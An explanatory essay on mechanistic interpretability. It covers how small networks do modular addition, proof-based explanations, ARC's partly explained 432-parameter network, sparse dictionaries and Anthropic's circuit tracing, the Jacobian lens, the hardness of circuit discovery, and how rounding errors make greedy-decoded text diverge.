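On the 7-position circle, the Clock gives the correct answer a lead of 0.38 over the runner-up for every sum. The Pizza's lead depends on how far apart the two added numbers are on the circle. It is 0.34 for 5 + 4, where the numbers are neighbours, and only 0.08 for 5 + 2, where they are nearly opposite.

Knowing which method a network uses therefore helps predict which sums it will tend to get wrong. Zhong and colleagues checked this by cutting their Pizza network down to a single circle. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong when the two numbers differed by certain amounts, as the formula implies. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. A Clock network cut down to one circle also made mistakes, but their frequency did not depend on the difference between the numbers. Both networks were trained on the same task, so no one could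 have predicted these failures from the task alone.

Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with settings between standard and fixed attention to find out what determines which of the two methods a network learns. Stronger attention favoured the Clock, and wider networks switched to it only at higher attention strengths. But only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task had clearly circular representations, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those methods for future study.

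This weakens the premise that researchers have understood small networks. By 2023 they had understood some, but most of those that Zhong and colleagues trained on this one simple task worked differently. The variety may be partly superficial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract method underlies the different circuits. Even if that is right, anyone predicting how a particular network will fail still has to find out which circuit it has.

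### What the neurons do in between

Both papers also left unexplained how the MLP's 512 neurons, which can only pass on or block a sum, do trigonometry. Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the MLP and what comes out. Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input and established that it doubles the angle.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for Pizza networks. Students learn to estimate the area under a curve by filling it with thin rectangles and adding up their areas, and the neurons do something very similar. Each neuron responds to the same wave with a different shift φ, and its effect on the logits follows a second wave with twice that shift. Because the shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates an integral whose exact value is the required cosine:

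∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The sum over neurons differed from the integral by only 3% to 5% on average.

They also found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits of their supposed Pizza network, taken as a whole, while the Pizza formula explained 86%. The earlier account could not explain this. They traced it to a weaker second wave in each neuron, at twice the main frequency, which boosts the correct answer for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza method is weak. The account also doesn't fit every network equally well. Of 151 networks trained from different random starting points, 100 had the matching frequencies it requires in all their neurons, and 27 more had fewer than ten exceptions.

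This network adds two numbers below 59. After the first detailed explanation of it, researchers took almost two years to explain how the neurons in one version work.

### Proving accuracy without testing every input

A persuasive explanation can still be wrong or incomplete, so some researchers test explanations by trying to turn them into proofs. The simplest way to prove how accurate a network is is to run it on every possible input, but this requires no understanding of the network and soon takes too much computation. A network that picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 99 has 100 million possible inputs. A good explanation should make it possible to prove something about all of them from the weights, with much less computation.

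*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports an experiment of this kind on 151 small transformers that had no MLP and had learned to find the largest of several whole numbers. Yip and colleagues devised several proof strategies that relied on the network's mechanism to different degrees. For each proof, they estimated the number of arithmetic operations it took and divided the accuracy it guaranteed by the network's true accuracy. If a network is right 98% of the time and a proof guarantees 49%, the ratio is 0.5.

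Proofs that used less knowledge of a network's mechanism tended to be longer, which supports the idea that understanding a network reduces the computation needed. But even though researchers could explain how these networks worked, shorter proofs still gave weaker guarantees.

Yip and colleagues met the same problem in the MLP. Their network has 3,481 possible inputs, and checking the MLP on all of them takes on the order of 230 million operations. The work their proof requires grows only with the number of parameters. For each of the network's four main frequencies, the proof gives an upper bound on the error of the integral explanation. These bounds range from 48% to 70%, while the true errors, found by brute force, are 3% to 5%, so the bounds are 11 to 16 times too high. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of the approximation. Errors partly cancel where the rectangles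 are too crowded in one place and too sparse in the next, but Yip and colleagues had no computationally efficient way to account for this.

The loose guarantee is harmless for modular addition because a computer can quickly check every input. A language model has far too many possible prompts to check them all, so a proof would have to rely solely on understanding how the model works.

### A 432-parameter network that nobody has fully explained

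Even a network with a few hundred parameters can be hard to explain, which casts doubt on the idea that size is the only obstacle. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, put together *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into trying to understand one with 432 and did not succeed.

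The task of these three recurrent networks from ARC's work is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number at a time and update a small set of internal values after each.

| Parameters | Internal values | Length of list | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | all but 1 in 13,000 | full |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

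ARC's study of the 10-parameter network, which picks out the position of the second-largest of two numbers, led to a version with hand-picked weights that is always right and small enough to follow completely. It keeps two values, u and v, which start at zero. When it reads a number x, the new u is −u + v + x and the new v is u − v − x, with any negative result replaced by zero. After the last number, the first position gets the logit u − v and the second gets v − u. Given the list 3, 5, it reads 3 and stores (3, 0). It then reads 5 and stores (2, 0), because −3 + 5 = 2 and 3 − 5 is negative. The logits are 2 and −2, so it correctly picks the first position, which holds the 3. The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights are slightly off, so it can make a mistake when the two numbers are almost equal.

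ARC's unusually strict definition of an explanation requires an estimate of the network's accuracy derived from the weights instead of from test runs. To be useful, the estimate should be at least as close to the true accuracy as one from random tests that use the same amount of computation. ARC also has a more demanding test for full understanding, called surprise accounting, which measures in bits the coincidences that the explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. The total should be no higher than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. The explanation of the 10-parameter network comes to about 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible match for the selection from training.

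For the 432-parameter network, ARC explained part of the mechanism. One of the 16 internal values approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest one. Others hold the largest number with a different recent entry excluded. Comparing these maximums shows which entry is the largest and which comes second. ARC also built a network by hand on this principle, which has 22 internal values and gets 99% right. But the explanation covers only five of the trained network's 16 values. Most of the other 11 are densely connected to one another, and ARC couldn't match them to parts of the handmade network.

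The same network is easy to run and its accuracy is easy to measure, but nobody can explain it. At one operation a second, a person could work out its answer for a list of ten numbers in about an hour and 36 minutes. Running it on 10,000 random lists, which takes a computer very little time, gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would still consider it a major breakthrough if an estimate derived from the weights could match random testing.

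An explanation of the 432-parameter network may still be possible. ARC treats it as an open research problem and invites others to solve it. Its researchers also think the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding enormous ones. But the size argument holds only if small networks are already understood this fully, and they aren't.

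### Whether large networks differ only in amount

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard the network is to explain. The modular addition network has about 500 times as many parameters as ARC's 432-parameter network, yet researchers can say much more about how it works. This is partly because ARC sets a higher standard and partly because the larger network is more regular. A single formula, with a different shift for each neuron, describes hundreds of its neurons, whereas no such pattern is known for the tangled part of the smaller network.

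OpenAI researchers tested the effect of structure more directly in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In an ordinary transformer, which they call dense, nearly every neuron connects to every neuron in the next step. They trained transformers in which most of the weights had to be zero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. For a set of simple tasks, they then removed as much of each model as they could without hurting its performance on the task, and measured the size of the circuit that remained. The circuits in the sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text about equally well. When they removed only the circuit from the sparse model, performance on the task collapsed, which showed that the model relied on that circuit for the task.

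A follow-up by other researchers, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights. In an ordinary dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so knowing its value is little help in understanding its purpose. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually. The fraction was far lower in the dense comparison models, including Pythia-70m, which has only 70 million parameters.

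These results give some support to both sides. Two models with similar performance differed 16-fold in the size of their circuits, so what a model can do doesn't determine how hard it is to explain. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to make large models understandable. But it also means that ordinary models are hard to read for a reason other than the amount of arithmetic, namely that training spreads each task over many shared weights. The sparse models are purpose-built, and explaining one doesn't explain the model that a company already sells. As a possible way around this, the OpenAI researchers can train a sparse model together with an existing dense one, along with simple conversions called bridges that let layers from one stand in for layers of the other.

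The work of explaining a network can also grow much faster than the network itself. ARC explained the 10-parameter network largely by brute force. A ReLU neuron is either on or off, and once you know which neurons are on, the rest of the calculation is a weighted sum. Two neurons over two steps give at most 2^4 = 16 on-off patterns, and ARC had to check only six regions. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and ten steps, which allow up to 2^160 patterns, or about 10^48. Many of these can never occur, but far too many remain to check one by one. The number of potential patterns is about 10^47 times larger than in the 10-parameter network, although the number of parameters and, very roughly, the computation in a forward pass are only 43 times larger.

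A defender of the size view could correctly answer that this is still a problem of amount, but the amount of computation now grows much faster than in the hand-computation table. Faster chips can keep up with running a model, because the computation required grows in proportion to the model's size, but no foreseeable chip can keep up with the exponential growth in checking every case. To explain larger networks, researchers need to find regularities that cover vast numbers of cases at once, as the circle does, and nothing in the argument guarantees that every network has such regularities.

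Researchers studying modular addition also had the advantage of knowing exactly what the network was supposed to compute. The correct reply to an arbitrary prompt can't be specified so briefly. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that larger models solve harder tasks with more and larger circuits, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work, which would have to be automated for larger models. Circuit tracing, which attempts something similar on production models, has had partial success.

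### Turing's programme of a thousand units

The size argument also suggests that anything small enough should be predictable, but Turing gave an early counterexample. His programme for the Manchester computer used only 1,000 units of storage and, when given a sixteen-figure number, returned another within two seconds. He wrote that he would "defy anyone to learn from these replies sufficient about the programme" to predict its reply to a number they had not tried.

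The programme is tiny by modern standards. If its 1,000 units of storage are binary digits, which Turing uses to measure storage elsewhere in the paper, they take up as much space as about 62 weights in a typical 16-bit format. But there are 10^16 sixteen-figure numbers, so collecting the programme's reply to every one, at two seconds each, would take over 600 million years. In a thousand years, which Turing mentions as a reasonable time for such an investigation, someone could test fewer than two in every million.

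However, the predictor in this challenge sees only the replies, not the programme. Turing wrote earlier in the same paper that anyone with the table of a machine's states and rules can calculate what it will do. His programme therefore illustrates a limit that applies only to a predictor who doesn't have the programme.

Even the outsider is limited mainly by computing power. A sixteen-digit reply carries about 53 bits, so around 20 replies could in principle be enough to single out one programme of 1,000 bits. To find it, the outsider would have to try every possible programme and keep the one that fits, but there are 2^1000 of them, or about 10^301, and no computer could try more than a negligible fraction.

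Turing brought up the programme to answer people who said that humans can't be machines because nobody has found a complete set of laws for their behaviour. He replied that a search can fail even when the laws exist, as it would with his programme. Likewise, if a customer studies a chatbot's replies for years and still can't predict the next one, this isn't evidence of a fundamental limit, because the same would happen with a program that fits on an index card. In practice, a chatbot is easier to predict than Turing's programme, since its replies follow grammar, facts and habits of phrasing, and Turing presumably chose a programme whose replies showed no visible pattern.

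Someone who has the programme can get any of its replies within two seconds by running it on the same machine. But simple rules such as Wolfram's Rule 30, which fits on one line, suggest that even a small programme may have no shortcut for getting a reply with less computation.

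## How far large models have been explained

A single formula describes most of what the modular addition network does. Researchers would like similar explanations of large language models, which have thousands or millions of times as many parameters and use them for many tasks. If the only problem is that methods developed on small networks gradually lose accuracy as networks grow, that supports the size view, but if there is also a new kind of obstacle, scaling up the methods may not be enough. Researchers have so far found both gradual losses of accuracy and new obstacles.

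### Why one neuron can respond to many things

Many neurons in a language model respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, so working out what each neuron responds to often fails to explain the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues attribute this mixing partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

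Researchers look for separate concepts in a network, which they call features. A feature is usually a direction in the space of the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. For example, a network with two neurons can represent three features by giving them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To measure how strongly a feature is present, a later part of the network multiplies each activation by the feature's matching coordinate and adds the results.

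If only the first feature is present, the three measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing the negative numbers with zero gives the correct answer. If only the first two features are present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two measures only 0.5. If all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0), the same as when none are present.

Superposition works only if few features are present at once, and most concepts are absent from any given passage of ordinary text. A network with thousands of neurons also has room for a huge number of directions that barely interfere with one another. The modular addition network hardly needed superposition, since it represented its numbers with just five pairs of coordinates. Researchers who move from that network to a language model therefore face a new problem. It arises from the number of concepts the model has to represent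 relative to its number of neurons, which is not quite the same as the model's size.

### Sparse dictionaries

To separate the features again, researchers train a second network on the model's activations. The usual kind is a sparse autoencoder. If x is the list of activations at one point in the model, the autoencoder computes a list of feature strengths, a, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

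a = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec a

Training adjusts the two matrices and b to make the following sum small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i a_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many features at once. The columns of W_dec form the dictionary, with one direction per feature. A larger λ gives fewer active features, which are easier to interpret but rebuild the activations less accurately. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

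*The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an early success, a feature for "God" in a simple model with 512 neurons. In June 2024 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features. When its researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from these features, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the dictionary had missed much that mattered for prediction. The features also described what GPT-4 represented at one point in its computation, but not how it got from there to an output.

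A larger dictionary misses less, but it can also divide concepts too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, completes with the word "during", but found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also became narrower as the dictionary grew. A dictionary's entries therefore depend partly on how many the researchers allowed, so it is not simply a list of the model's concepts.

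### Replacing part of the model

Circuit tracing is Anthropic's attempt to explain how features produce an output. It uses a variant of the autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. Instead of rebuilding activations, the transcoder learns to imitate the model's MLPs, the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention. At layer ℓ, it reads the activations x^ℓ and computes feature strengths a^ℓ. It then estimates the MLP's output y^ℓ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

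a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ'≤ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ'→ℓ} a^{ℓ'}

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and outputs zero otherwise. Replacing all the original model's MLPs with the estimates produces a replacement model made of readable features and the original attention.

Ameisen and colleagues found that, for a small 18-layer model and a dictionary of 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's about 50% of the time. They left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. But if errors were independent, the replacement model would match the original on ten such tokens in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. It also almost certainly takes more arithmetic to run than the original, because it computes millions of feature values in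 place of the neurons.

The same paper gives the clearest evidence that accuracy falls gradually with size:

| Model | Features in the dictionary | Features active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Haiku had three times as many features available as the other model and used almost three times as many per token, but its error was still nearly twice as high. Larger dictionaries reduced the error for both models. If that trend continued far enough, explaining a large model would be a matter of having enough computing power, as the size view predicts.

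Because the replacement model is so often wrong, the researchers correct it for each prompt they want to explain. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's estimate, and add these differences to the replacement model as error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information the model takes from each earlier token, at their values from the original run. The corrected version, called a local replacement model, gives exactly the same logits as the original.

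That perfect match isn't evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss. If an MLP outputs 10 and the features account for 8, the error term is 2. If the features accounted for only 1, the error term would be 9 and the total would still be correct. The error terms are different on a new prompt, and computing them requires running the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. The local replacement model can help explain an output that the original model has already produced, but it can't predict the next one by itself.

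From the local replacement model, the researchers draw an attribution graph for one output token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The strength of the link from feature s to feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the strength of feature s and w_{s→t} is the weight connecting the two. Adding up all the links into a feature gives its total input, so the graph shows how much each source contributed. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. The researchers remove the least important nodes, which typically leaves a tenth of them at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, and people have to group related features by hand before they can follow it.

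### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because researchers can check a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and find out exactly when it is active. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku computes the answer along parallel paths. One path computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Other paths estimate the sum with different degrees of precision, including one that gives roughly 92. The late layers combine these results into 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

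The last-digit path includes features that respond to a particular pair of digits, such as 6 and 9. The architecture requires an intermediate step like this because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. A feature's total input, before the threshold, is a number that depends on the first addend plus a number that depends on the second, so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 must add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. A feature that was active for both 1+4 and 2+3 would therefore also be active for at least one of the other two sums, which equal 4 and 6.

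To test the account, the researchers reversed the sign of certain features and let the original model finish. Reversing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final 9 should give a last digit of 2, from 6 + 6, but the answer was 91. Only the last digit changed both times, as the account predicts, but the rule for the new digit worked only once. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to take such number patterns too seriously.

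As with modular addition, nobody needs the explanation to predict the right answer, so it is useful for predicting what the model does when it fails or when someone interferes with it. The two cases may have more in common, because Kantamneni and Tegmark, whom Ameisen and colleagues cite, found number representations in language models consistent with the circle-based Clock method.

Even on this task, the researchers mislabelled features when they looked only at example texts. They thought one feature was for sums ending in 5 until they checked it against all the sums and found it was for the pair 6 and 9. Concepts like "harmful request" have no complete list of cases to check against, so labels for those features are probably less reliable.

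### Where the graphs fail

Anthropic's researchers estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even in these, the graphs explain only part of the model's computation.

The most basic gap in attribution graphs is that they don't explain why the model attends to particular words. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it, because the researchers froze the attention patterns. The model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt", which is also the current word. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph similarly connects the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt and leaves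 out the step that identifies 1945 as correct.

Adding features to the dictionary wouldn't fix this problem, and the model's size doesn't cause it. Researchers had already explained the "Aunt Sally" pattern in two-layer models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards in this respect. They suggest tracing how pairs of features, one at each token, produce attention between the tokens. With 235 active features per token, there could be up to 55,000 pairs to trace for every two tokens in each attention head.

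Unusual prompts cause another kind of failure. When the researchers asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capital letters, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its cause. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text and imitated the model poorly on anything else. People most want to use explanations to predict what a model will do in unusual cases, because they have the fewest past examples of them to go on.

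Finally, the graphs include only active features, but inactive ones can matter just as much. Haiku has features that lead it to decline questions it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model invented an answer may therefore require finding out why a certain feature was inactive, and tens of millions of features are inactive at any moment. Researchers can look for the relevant ones by comparing similar prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about a made-up Michael Batkin, but only if they already have some idea what to compare.

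### Predicting the effect of a swap

An explanation is more convincing if someone can use it to predict an output before the model produces it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a case in which Anthropic's researchers told Haiku about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe abdominal pain, a mild headache and nausea. They asked which other symptom to check for, and Haiku suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the features for pre-eclampsia, its first suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits the other diagnosis it had represented, a disorder of the biliary system.

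Some explanations also carry over from one model to another. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude Haiku first retrieves Texas and then Austin, and researchers found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from a different company. People got both results by reading graphs. *ADAG* (2026) introduces a system that automatically groups the features and describes them, which could make this kind of work take much less effort.

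The most extensive tests so far are in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July 2026. The paper introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens that translates activations in the middle of the model into words. The researchers took a thousand prompts and calculated how a small change to the activations at a given layer would affect the final layer, at the current token and at later ones. They then averaged the results into one matrix for each layer:

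J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t, and t' is the same token or a later one. Multiplying new activations by this matrix, and then by the matrix the model uses to compute its logits, gives a ranked list of the words that such activations, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point.

In one test, the model had to complete a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens already ranked "fight" highly, and the model went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight." Gurnee and colleagues then reran the model, replacing the direction for "fight" in its activations with the one for "light". This time the line ended in "morning light". The change affected an earlier word as well as the rhyme, so the model had been using the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up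 to it. In this example, someone with the lens could have predicted how the line would end before the model wrote any of it.

Other prompts required an unstated intermediate step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To swap in "ant", the researchers measured how much of the activations lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two amounts, and changed nothing else. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Swapping the animals took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to look up the number, and that the swap didn't work simply because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8".

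On 50 prompts of this type, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers specified the answer in advance, and a random change would almost never produce it. In a harder test, they applied the same swap to prompts about different facts related to one concept, such as the capital, language and continent of France. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Swaps worked well for countries and badly for number words, which the lens detected only weakly.

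A swap can also have no effect at all, depending on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
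| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Check for a change of language (one sentence is in French) | Yes | Yes |

The model apparently uses one representation of the language to answer questions about it and another to write in it, and the lens picks up only the first. The lens also failed to show how the model decides where to break lines. When the model continued a text with lines of a certain width, almost no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't change where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

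The words the lens finds account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, and the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable. When the researchers removed the ten strongest of these words at each token, except any the model was about to write, the model's accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to nearly zero in the most severe version of the test. Its next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less. So the lens helps explain the steps in some of the model's reasoning, but not most of what determines its exact wording. The lens works only for concepts that fit in a single token, and using it requires running the model at least as far as the layer being read.

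### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even with perfect features, researchers would have to work out which parts of a model produce a given behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard this search is in MLPs. They define a circuit as a subset of the neurons, and call it sufficient for an input if running it alone gives the same output as the whole network.

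The whole network is always a sufficient circuit, so the useful question is whether a small one exists. Testing a candidate on one input is easy, because you only have to run it. But an MLP with 512 neurons has 2^512 subsets of neurons, or about 10^154, far too many to test. Adolfi and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a sufficient circuit below a given size exists, even for one input. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

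The problem is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because then even testing one candidate may be infeasible. It remains hard even if the network is shallow, or if the circuit only has to be within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

Other versions of the problem are easy. A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit that contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. To find one, researchers can remove neurons one at a time from the whole network until the output changes, then put the last neuron back. The resulting circuit is sufficient, and the restored neuron is essential to it. For 512 neurons this takes at most 512 runs, but many of the remaining neurons may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method also removes one component at a time, which may be why it finds useful circuits that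 are often larger than necessary. It may also be why some circuits match a model on tested inputs but fail on others.

These proofs concern the worst case. If NP-complete problems are as hard as most researchers believe, no efficient algorithm works for all possible MLPs, but those include strange networks that nobody would train. A trained network may have regularities that make the search easy, as the modular addition network does. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but think the evidence is against it, because existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that don't behave like the model. That evidence is much weaker than a proof, since a method can fail on an easy problem. Adolfi and colleagues also note that solvers for satisfiability, another NP-complete problem, work reasonably well in practice, and that researchers could translate the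 one-input version of circuit finding into satisfiability.

The proofs also don't imply that a model's output is hard to compute, because running the whole network still produces it. They would matter for predicting the output with less computation than running the network if the only way to do so were to find a small circuit that does the same job. An explanation can also be useful without using the smallest circuit, so the difficulty of finding that circuit doesn't prove that the model is hard to understand.

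### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

Researchers disagree about how much of a large model to try to explain. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that years of work have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave because the field started from a flawed assumption. They think a system this complex may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather start with large-scale patterns in a model's activations than with neurons and circuits, much as meteorologists study storms without following individual molecules.

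Gurnee and colleagues predicted the answers a model would give after a swap and were right 70% of the time on their two-step prompts, so the claim that the field has provided no insight now looks too strong. But their lens also supports part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's case. It averages a model's behaviour over a thousand prompts instead of tracing individual neurons, which makes it closer to the kind of method Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than to a full account of the mechanism.

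Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also moved away from complete explanations. Its researchers announced in March 2025 that they would give less priority to sparse autoencoders, according to the AI Frontiers version of the article. Later that year the team described its new approach as pragmatic. It would choose a concrete safety problem, use the simplest method that might work, and judge progress by results on a measurable task. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had already seen a full explanation succeed as first author of the modular addition study.

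The best objection to the pragmatic approach is that a tool can pass every available test and still fail on something new. A detector that finds hidden intentions in a hundred test models may miss them in the next one if that model represents them differently. To be certain about all of a model's outputs, researchers would need to explain everything that can affect them, including whatever is in the error terms. A pragmatist can reply that no one is close to doing so, and that an imperfect detector is better than none.

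Others still hope for a much more complete explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in an April 2025 essay, expected to have an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Amodei also notes there that AI can predict patterns in DNA and proteins that people struggle to understand, and that interpretability has begun to help explain them. But just as an MRI scan can reveal a tumour without showing what the patient will say next, such a tool could leave the exact wording of a model's reply as hard to predict as it is now.

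Those who expect full reverse-engineering can point out that larger dictionaries have reduced the error, systems like *ADAG* are starting to automate the manual work, and nobody has proved the goal impossible for trained models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) observes that successes are multiplying quickly even though many outsiders remain dismissive. But in its 2025 post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic acknowledged that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do", and ARC's 432-parameter network is still only partly explained.

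Researchers also don't know what the unexplained remainder consists of. If the error terms mostly contain features that a larger dictionary would find, researchers can expect to keep making progress by training larger dictionaries. If they contain a vast number of small, unrelated adjustments, each of which matters on a few prompts, a complete explanation might be as long as the model and take as much computation to use.

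## Sensitivity to small differences

An explanation that leaves out many small adjustments may still predict a model's output if small errors stay small. In some systems, such as the weather, small errors grow until they change the outcome completely. Several papers from 2026 report signs of this in language models and describe the models as chaotic. If they are right, a rounding error could eventually change a model's answer completely, and a slightly wrong explanation could predict an answer completely different from the model's.

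### What chaos means

A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but it never settles into a repeating cycle, and two copies that start out almost identical move apart exponentially. If the copies start a small distance δ(0) apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

|δ(t)| ≈ |δ(0)| · e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average growth rate per step. Differences grow if λ is positive and shrink if it is negative. The formula holds only while the distance is small, because the copies of a bounded system can't keep moving apart forever.

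For a simple example, take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by ten, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. Starting from 0.31415926, this gives 0.1415926, then 0.415926, and so on. Differences grow tenfold at each step, so λ = ln 10, or about 2.3. A second copy that starts at 0.31415927 is at 0.7 after seven steps, when the first is at 0.6. Someone who knows only the first four digits of the starting number can predict four steps at most, and every further digit adds one more step. In general, a predictor who can tolerate an error of size Δ can see ahead about

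t ≈ (1/λ) · ln(Δ / |δ(0)|)

steps. Because of the logarithm, even a much better measurement of the start extends the forecast only a little.

### How a rounding error changes the text

Two texts can't diverge gradually, because the next token is either the same or different. With greedy decoding, a rounding difference changes the text only when the logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits, is very small.

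Suppose token A has a logit of 14.20 and token B has 14.18, a margin of 0.02. If the second run lowers A by 0.01 and raises B by 0.02, B gains 0.03 on A and is chosen instead. If the second run raises both by 5, A still leads by 0.02. The choice changes exactly when another token gains more on the leader than the margin between them. The model then reads the new token as part of its input, so the two runs now process different texts and differ by more than rounding error.

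Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, measured how often changing the number format changes a model's output. They used greedy decoding to run six models, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, on the same maths and programming problems in two 16-bit formats, bfloat16 and float16. Across the models, the two formats produced different text on 49% to 100% of the prompts, while repeated runs in a single format were bit-for-bit identical. In most of the models, the first different token typically came 34 to 50 tokens into the answer.

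For the smallest model, TinyLlama, they compared the 59 maths problems on which the text differed with the 41 on which it stayed the same:

| Measured at one step of the answer | Text differed | Text stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between formats inside the network | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Difference between formats across all the logits | 4.93 | 5.56 |
| Logit margin | 0.039 | 5.73 |

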